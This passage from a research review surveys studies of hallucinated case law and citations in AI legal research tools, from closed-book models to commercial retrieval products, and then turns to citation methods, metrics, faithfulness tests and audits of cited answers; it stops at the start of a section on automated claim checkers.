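Early closed-book results were very poor. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models about US court cases, for example what the case with a given citation had decided. The models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions on average, according to Magesh and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the earlier study. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the models' statements about what a case had decided and found that only 42 contained no hallucination.

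Those models are now several generations old. To see whether newer ones invent fewer cases, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, and in the subscription database Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the citation combined one case's name with another's volume and page number. For example, one citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" gave the page where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* begins.

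About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The cause of the rise is unclear. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while later models cited less famous ones, which a model is more likely to get wrong from memory. This can't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rates.

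These rates are minimums, because they don't count real cases cited for points they don't support. The risk is also higher for a whole document than for a single citation. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the risk further.

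Models seem to hallucinate more often when citing case law than when citing statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models write 189 answers to essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 bar exams. A law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. A likely reason is that legal writing quotes the main codes far more often than most court decisions.

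These averages mostly reflect OpenAI's o3, which produced 60% of the mentions and 80% of the hallucinations. Choi and colleagues also tried three kinds of prompt, and the table shows the share of hallucinated mentions for each.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and the relevant statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
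| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Supplying the statutes helped all three models, though o3 still averaged six hallucinated references per answer. The models recalled precedents least reliably, and the prompt contained none for them to copy.

GPT-4o's low hallucination rates are less impressive than they look, because a model can keep its rate down by citing very little. Given only the question, GPT-4o mentioned 103 laws and precedents in 21 answers, while o3 mentioned 681. The law faculty who graded the essays put all 63 of GPT-4o's answers in the lowest category.

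### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal publishers sell tools that search their databases before answering. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that this retrieval step "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. That spring, Magesh and colleagues tested this kind of claim with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong.

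Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice books, and 70 concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 were false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

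The researchers pasted each question into three commercial tools and graded the replies by hand, using their typology of accurate, incomplete and hallucinated answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

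All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, so retrieval helped. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Part of that gap may come from answer length, since a longer answer has more statements that can be wrong.

The 17% hallucination rate for Ask Practical Law AI makes the tool look more reliable than it is. It searches only practice articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and most of its replies were incomplete, meaning they were refusals or lacked citations. Among the remaining replies, nearly half were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI on the same measure.

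### Where the commercial tools went wrong

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and infer what had probably gone wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
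|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The most common problem with Lexis+ AI was its search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. Some sources did not apply because they came from the wrong court, concerned the wrong statute, or had been overruled by a later court.

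Westlaw more often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them, and better search would not fix most of these errors. One answer stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. Another stated that a court had recognized the intellectual property rights of players of the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. A third stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

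Westlaw also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and added citations afterward, leaving out any case marked as bad law in Westlaw's records. If so, the user received an outdated rule without the citation that would have shown it was outdated.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the company as saying that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Thomson Reuters then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research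 hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied on its site, Legal Current, that internal tests based on customers' actual use had found about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the study's 42%. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company added that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection".

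The objection about question types is fair, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But only the companies know what their customers ask, and they had published no test results that outsiders could check. Even 90% accuracy would mean one inaccurate answer in ten, far more than "nearly zero".

### A later test of other tools

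The tools have changed since then. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the researchers had tested the first. A July 2025 test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and practicing lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

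The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products received 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. These scores support the headline of LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), but the lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers often lost points because their short answers omitted details in the reference answer.

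Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with minor factual errors or omissions could still earn two. An accuracy score of 80% is therefore an average of 2.4 points per answer. That average could mean that 80% of answers were perfect and the rest earned no points, or that 40% were perfect and 60% had minor faults. The share of answers with an error could be far higher than 20%, and the published scores do not show how much higher.

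Each question also came with a hint about where to look, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question," which made it easier. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado, where a repeal had taken effect on July 1, just as testing began.

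ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a ruling or statute and then answered from memory. Graders often gave partial credit for these answers, which may help a lawyer who needs a starting point but are not grounded. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources.

The largest vendors are missing from these results, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for an earlier version of the legal research test declined to take part in this one. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The test is therefore weak evidence about legal AI products in general, and it cannot show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool has improved since 2024.

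### Counting claims and counting answers

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight question-answering systems themselves, so they could see exactly which text the model received. Each system combined keyword search (BM25) or embedding search (E5) with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions, in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The questions came from a benchmark introduced in the same paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.

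Software then split each answer into claims and checked them one by one. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. This gives two different rates:

- The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated.
- The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim.

If an answer has *n* claims and each has the same independent probability *c* of being hallucinated, the two are related as follows:

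> answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With BM25 and GPT-5, the average answer about the GDPR had 17.9 claims, of which 1.5% were hallucinated. The formula predicts that 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%, of answers will have at least one hallucinated claim. The measured rate was 20.1%. Here are the results for all eight systems:

| System | Claims per answer, GDPR | Claim-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, GDPR | Claim-level rate, civil code | Answer-level rate, civil code |
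|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
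| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 had half the claim-level rate of E5 with GPT-4o but the same answer-level rate, because its answers were more than twice as long. A vendor could advertise either figure. The answer-level rate is more useful to someone who plans to rely on a whole answer, while the claim-level rate is better for estimating how many corrections a reviewer will have to make.

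The formula works less well for the weakest systems. For BM25 with Llama on the civil code, which averaged 6.1 claims per answer, it predicts that 70% of answers will contain a hallucination, but the measured rate was 45.8%. Hallucinated claims tend to cluster in the same answers, and answers vary in length. Both lower the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Even so, affected answers more often had one hallucinated claim than several. With E5 and GPT-4, for example, 27 of the 30 affected answers about the GDPR had only one. This means less of each answer is wrong, but a single hallucinated claim among several good ones is easy to miss.

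Retrieved passages also count as support here even if they don't answer the question, so the rates leave out errors that come from relying on the wrong passage. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, Das and colleagues report that the reference answer supported only about half of the claims. Nearly all the others had support in a retrieved passage but not in the reference answer, so the 1.5% rate doesn't include them. Many of these were probably harmless extra details. Others may have been like the answer "within 14 days" to the lodger, which section 14 of the invented Deposits Act fully supports but section 31 makes wrong.

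The benchmark also labels questions by the kind of user who might ask them. With BM25 and Llama, 80% of answers to citizens' questions about the civil code had a hallucinated claim, against 26% for legal experts' questions. With BM25 and GPT-5, the rates were 3% for citizens' questions and 12% for experts'. GPT-4 wrote the questions for both groups, so these figures are weak evidence of how often systems hallucinate when real citizens ask.

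### Questions that assume something false

A good answer to a false-premise question corrects the user's mistake. For example, one of the benchmark's questions asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Das and colleagues report that many systems accepted the premise and based their answers on it.

The benchmark has only eight of these questions about the GDPR and five about the civil code, which is too few to measure how often this happens. One answer changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points for the GDPR and 20 for the civil code. BM25 with Mixtral had a hallucinated claim in every answer on the civil code, and BM25 with GPT-5 had none on either text.

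A second set of questions gives better evidence. A legal expert from outside the team wrote 142 new questions, half about each text, and Das and colleagues ran six of the eight systems on them. The new questions included 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR. All six systems hallucinated claims in a larger share of their answers to these than to general research questions. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rate was 30.8% on false-premise questions and 15.6% on general ones. For E5 with GPT-4, it was 11.5% and zero. On the civil code, false-premise questions were harder for four of the six systems. These rates don't directly show how often a system accepted the false premise, because an answer that rejects it can still contain another unsupported claim.

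Magesh and colleagues found the opposite in the commercial tools they tested, which were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other type. For example, Lexis+ AI identified the mistaken premise in a question about a filing deadline and cited the section that Congress had since amended. Grading explains part of the difference. For these questions only, a refusal counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources, and Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of them. The false premises may also have been easier to spot, since theft of sunlight is absurd, while a public registry for privacy assessments sounds like something the GDPR might require.

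### Is GPT-5 better than GPT-4?

On the benchmark, BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rates. On the expert's questions, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 with both search methods. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim and the share with at least one contradicted claim, which Das and colleagues call the strict rate.

| System | Unsupported, GDPR | Contradicted, GDPR | Unsupported, civil code | Contradicted, civil code |
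|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 23.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 12.7% | 33.8% | 19.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 23.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 12.7% | 25.4% | 23.9% |

GPT-5's answers were longer, but its claim-level rates were higher too, so length is not the only reason. The rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code was 8.3% on the benchmark and 33.8% here. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize beyond the benchmark. Llama's poor results do, but the choice of the best system, which a buyer would care about most, does not.

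They also conclude from the strict rates that GPT-5 is less prone to severe errors, because it contradicted the evidence less often in three of the four comparisons and equally often in the fourth. But something is wrong with these rates. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so the strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary one. GPT-4's strict rate is higher on both texts with both search methods.

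The benchmark paper suggests why. Its hallucination figures match the ordinary claim-level rates and exclude any claim that either the reference answer or a retrieved passage supports. The strict rate apparently compares each claim with only one of these texts. A claim that a passage supports but the reference answer contradicts would then count as contradicted but not as unsupported. This explanation is an inference from the definitions and the matching figures.

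A more serious problem is that the software's contradiction labels are often wrong. Das and colleagues compared them with the findings of a legal expert, who had identified seven contradicted claims about the GDPR. The software found only one of these and marked dozens of other claims as contradicted, so fewer than 3% of its contradiction labels were right. On the civil code, it found eight of 24 contradicted claims, and about a quarter of its contradiction labels were right. The evidence that GPT-5 contradicts the law less often than GPT-4 is therefore very weak. The ordinary rates are somewhat more reliable, because the software was much better at recognizing supported claims.

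### Why the percentages can't be compared

The lodger's answer shows how much depends on the definition. "Within 14 days after your tenancy ends (section 14)" cites a real provision and repeats it correctly, but it is wrong for someone who lives in the owner's home. Each study's method would treat it differently:

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | What counts against the system | The lodger's answer |
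|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Case citations | No such case, or the name and reference don't match | No error, since the provision exists |
| Choi and colleagues | Mentions of laws and precedents | A wrong name or number, or a quotation that contradicts the source | No error |
| Das and colleagues | Claims, or answers | A claim that neither the reference answer nor a retrieved passage supports | No error, since section 14 supports it |
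| Magesh and colleagues | Answers | Any false statement, or a citation that does not support the answer | Hallucinated |
| Vals AI | Points | Errors and omissions, by seriousness | Zero points for accuracy |

Liu and colleagues checked only case citations, so the first row applies their rule to a statute.

The commercial tools of 2024 hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions and BM25 with GPT-5 on 8% to 20%, but these figures do not show that systems improved. The second range would be higher under the stricter definition of Magesh and colleagues. The systems in the BM25 test also had an easier search, since each searched only one known law, while a commercial tool has to choose among the statutes and cases of a whole country. GPT-4 wrote the questions for the BM25 test from the text of the law, while lawyers chose difficult questions for the commercial tools.

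Comparisons within a study are safer because the questions and grading stay the same. They suggest that retrieval reduces hallucination, at least in the tools of 2024. They also show that, with the same search method, Llama 3.1 8B makes a larger share of unsupported claims than GPT-4o or GPT-5. It is unclear which of the other models is best, since Mixtral, an open model, had lower rates than GPT-5 on the benchmark when both used E5.

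The newest model in these five studies is GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The studies included no Gemini model, and their only Claude model was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Butler and Butler tested the slightly newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Australian criminal law, but only with questions about one guide for judges. None of the five studies tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These models are far more capable in general, but invented citations rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which is a good reason to measure the newer models' legal answers rather than assume they have improved.

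## Do citations keep an answer to its source?

A citation lets a reader check one clause instead of a whole contract. But a system can cite a clause that does not support its claim, or cite the right clause for an answer that the model took from memory. The risk of each depends partly on how the system produces its citations.

### Four ways to produce a citation

Suppose a tenant asks a language model when her landlord must return her deposit. In the simplest method, the model cites the lease as it answers. Software numbers the passages of the lease and puts them into the prompt, with an instruction to give a passage number after each sentence. The model predicts "[2]" the same way it predicts any other word, so the citation doesn't guarantee that passage 2 supports the sentence before it.

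A system can instead add citations to a finished answer. The model writes without references, and a second step searches for the passage that best matches each sentence. If the model answered from memory, there may be no passage that supports the sentence, but a simple search will still return the closest match.

In quote-first answering, the model selects relevant sentences from the lease and then answers from those alone. It has less irrelevant text to confuse it, but it can't consider an exception it didn't select. It may also change a word while copying.

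Software can prevent miscopied quotations. The model gives the number of a sentence, such as "sentence 14", and a program copies that sentence from the file. The quoted words are then certain to be in the document, though the model may have chosen the wrong sentence.

*Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) describes Anthropic's Citations feature as a response to the risk that a model will ignore the text it receives and answer from its training data. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the software splits each document into sentences. Claude then writes an answer with pointers to those sentences, and the software turns each pointer into the exact text and its location, which for a PDF is a page number. A developer who wants references to a specific clause of a lease, such as 12(2), can supply each paragraph as a separate block.

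The documentation warns that the feature does not guarantee a citation for every value a user asks Claude to extract. It also can't cite a scanned contract without extractable text. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that in internal tests the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial AI company Endex, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to zero. Having software copy the cited text should have that effect, but the figure does not measure how often Claude pointed to the right sentence.

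### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual scores for citations come from ALCE, a benchmark built from three sets of general-knowledge questions and introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall measures how much of the answer the cited passages support, and citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful. Both depend on a program, φ, that returns 1 if a text supports a statement and 0 if it does not.

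- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ returns 1 for all its cited passages taken together. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without its help.

The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. In the lease, clause 12(1) sets the deposit, 12(2) gives the deadline and allows a deduction for damage, and 12(3) forbids deductions for wear and tear. Here is an invented answer about the lease.

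| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lease requires a deposit of $1,500." | 12(1) | 1 | 1 |
| "The landlord must return the deposit within 21 days after you return the keys." | 12(2) and 12(3) | 1 | 1 for 12(2), 0 for 12(3) |
| "The landlord must also pay interest on the deposit." | 12(2) | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations are useful, so precision is 50%. Many studies combine the two scores into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 57% here.

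The rule about irrelevant citations allows a claim to cite two provisions when it needs both. If one clause lets a company share information with its "Representatives" and another defines that word to include accountants, neither clause alone shows that the company may share information with its accountant. Removing either citation would leave the claim unsupported, so both count as precise.

Neither score measures completeness. The second sentence in the table omits the deduction for damage but still has a recall of 1. Gao and colleagues show the extreme case of a system that copies the first passage it retrieves and cites that passage. Its citation scores are almost perfect, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness to catch such shortcuts.

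### Which method works best?

Gao and colleagues compared several methods using an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The table shows results for 1,000 ambiguous factual questions, with Wikipedia as the source. Correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the response.

| Method | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while answering, from 5 passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
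| The same, keeping the best of 4 answers | 40.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Extract snippets from 10 passages, then answer | 41.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Answer from memory, then add citations | 38.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The system answered almost as accurately from memory as from the passages, but the citations added afterward to the answers from memory supported only about a quarter of the sentences. A reader who checked only whether the answers were correct would not notice this.

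Choosing the best of four answers improved the citations. The system chose the answer with the highest citation recall, so a higher recall score was almost certain, but human graders also found the citations better. The snippet method did worse than citing directly from full passages. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting before answering, because the snippets came from twice as many passages and the model had less context for each.

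Adding citations afterward works much better if the model had the sources when it wrote the answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B answer ALCE questions from supplied passages, then gave the answers to a smaller model trained to add citations. The smaller model's citations had nearly the same F1 as Llama's own (59.8% against 59.7%), with higher precision (65.9% against 58.1%) and lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%). Adding citations afterward therefore seems less harmful than answering from memory.

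More recent work trains models to collect evidence before answering. *REFACT* (2026) teaches a model to restate facts from a long document as it reasons, and to judge when restating them will help. The paper reports better answers and better citations. But the model restates the facts itself, so a lawyer who needs the exact words of a clause would still want software to copy them from the document.

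### Training a model to cite

Training data with good citations is expensive, because someone has to find the right sentences for each claim. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, avoided some of this cost by having the model score its own citations. They remove the cited sentences from the document and measure whether the model would still write the same statement, then repeat the test with only the cited sentences. For a statement *r*, a document *C* and cited sentences *E*, the reward is:

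> reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model gives the statement that the landlord has 21 days a probability of 0.8 after reading only clause 12(2), and 0.1 after reading the lease without that clause. Citing 12(2) then scores ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the probability is 0.05 after reading only clause 12(3), and 0.85 after reading the lease without it, citing 12(3) scores about −2.8. The model therefore learns to prefer the citation that its answer depended on.

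Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a small model that other researchers had trained on answers with sentence-level citations. Its average citation F1 on a benchmark of long documents was 73.8%. Sampling ten possible citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised F1 to 77.5%. Training on about 2,000 examples of better and worse citations, then sampling again, raised it to 79.1%. GPT-4o, which was not trained specifically for this task, scored 65.6%.

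The training had to correct for citation length because high-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. Without this correction, F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1% to 60.5%, below its level before training.

Better citations did not make the answers much more accurate. The correctness score rose from 69.6% before this training to 69.8% after. A similar model trained on the same questions without citations scored 67.6%. These results suggest that citation training mainly makes an answer easier to check.

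Later systems train other parts of the task. *FineRef* (2026) teaches a model to draft its citations, look for errors and correct them. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find the paper a scientist cited for a given passage, which raised its success rate from 49.4% to 59.8%. That task is more like finding the right precedent than finding the right clause in a lease.

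### How much text should a citation cover?

A one-sentence citation is quick to check but often does not prove the claim. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models complete documents divided into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared statements with about the same total amount of cited text. In 12 of 16 comparisons, F1 was highest with blocks of four or eight sentences. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, F1 rose from 37% with single-sentence blocks to 67% with blocks of eight.

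Across the models, F1 with the best block size was 2% to 97% higher than with the finest blocks, with a median gain of 40%, while answer correctness hardly changed. Wang and colleagues chose the best size after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain. The scoring also favors larger blocks somewhat, because it counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is relevant.

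The finding suits legal drafting because a citation to a whole clause includes a list's opening words as well as the relevant item. A tool could cite the clause and highlight its key sentence.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the prompt and helped cause the model to make the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a passage that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

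They tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents, on real user questions with passages from Wikipedia:

1. The model answered each question from five passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, without any context.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its prompt.
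4. The researchers counted how often it cited the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time (116 of 936 cases) if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

These are serious citation errors, since a bare phrase at the end of a document supports nothing. They are weaker evidence that the model answered from memory, because the passage it originally cited was still available. The model may have taken the answer from that passage and then added a citation wherever the same words appeared. The rates also come from prompts designed to cause errors, so they don't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model and describe their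 evidence as limited.

A tenant who opens clause 12(2) and finds the 21-day deadline has the support she needs, whether or not the model used the clause to answer. But whether the model used it matters to someone who wants to rely on the system's next answer without checking it. A model that answers from memory and adds citations afterward will do well on standard contracts, but will answer "30 days" when an unusual contract requires 45. A developer can test for this by changing the number in the contract and checking whether the answer changes too.

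### What an accurate quotation can hide

An exact quotation with a correct link can still mislead. If a system answered the lodger by quoting section 14 of the invented Deposits Act, its citation recall and precision would both be 100%, even though the answer would leave out the exception in section 31.

*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes checking for such omissions by judging both whether the citation supports the answer's words and whether the answer preserves an important relationship in the source. The paper tests the software that records these judgments but does not measure how often answers leave out something important.

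An exact quotation can also come from a repealed law. Software that copies text from a file copies an old version just as accurately as a current one. Anthropic's feature returns the document's title with each citation, so a developer could include the version date in the title. The reader would know which version the quotation came from, but not whether it was still in force.

Citations help least when the document doesn't address the question, because there is no sentence to cite. Requiring a citation for every sentence may even lead the model to cite an irrelevant clause.

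### Audits of cited answers

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of early AI search engines. Later researchers use their audit as evidence that such systems often cite inaccurately. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues ran a larger, automated audit of nine public systems, using 303 questions (*DeepTRACE*, 2025). Some were search engines that write a short answer, and others were "deep research" agents that search repeatedly and write a long report.

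GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, a simpler measure than ALCE's precision.

| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
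| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini's accuracy instead of 50.3%. Even the best system, with an accuracy of 79%, made roughly 40 bad citations per report because its reports were so long, with about 142 statements each and 1.4 citations per statement.

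The last column is harder to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, yet only 2.5% of the reports' relevant statements had any support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. GPT-5's judgments of support also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 examples).

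In an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists judged AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of responses, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions (EBU, 2025).

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a more recent audit, examined the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results for medical questions. An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

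Automatic checkers can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. An audit that relies on one checker without comparing its judgments with people's could therefore be too strict or too lenient.

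None of these audits tested questions about a single binding document. Citing one contract is easier than choosing among millions of web pages, so citations may be more accurate for contracts than these rates suggest. But web pages often repeat the same fact, while a contract usually has only one clause that supports a given claim.

### Do readers open the sources?

Citations make an answer easier to check, but they help only if readers use them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

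The study counted only clicks on the first three cited sources, and most searches have lower stakes than a question about a lease. It also can't show that the overviews caused people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers accounted for query type and each person's habits.

People seem to do little checking even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. A sample of 12 students is weak evidence about lawyers, who have professional reasons to check.

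Bad citations mainly reassure readers who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some of a chatbot's answers had random citations. When participants checked those citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, though this comparison included only 193 checked questions. People who checked citations also reported less trust in general. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

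Better interfaces could make citations easier to check. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) argues that ordinary citation links are hard to verify, and proposes an interface that reveals the evidence in small steps, starting with short excerpts. For a question about a lease, a tool could display the cited clause beside the answer. The tenant would then see, without clicking anything, the deduction for damage that the answer left out.

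## Can software check whether a document supports a claim?

If people rarely open the sources, software could compare each answer with its source and flag the claims that the source does not support. A law firm could run such a checker on every answer before a lawyer reads it. How useful the checker is depends on how often it passes unsupported claims and how often it flags supported ones.

### From an answer to a set of labels

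A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims.
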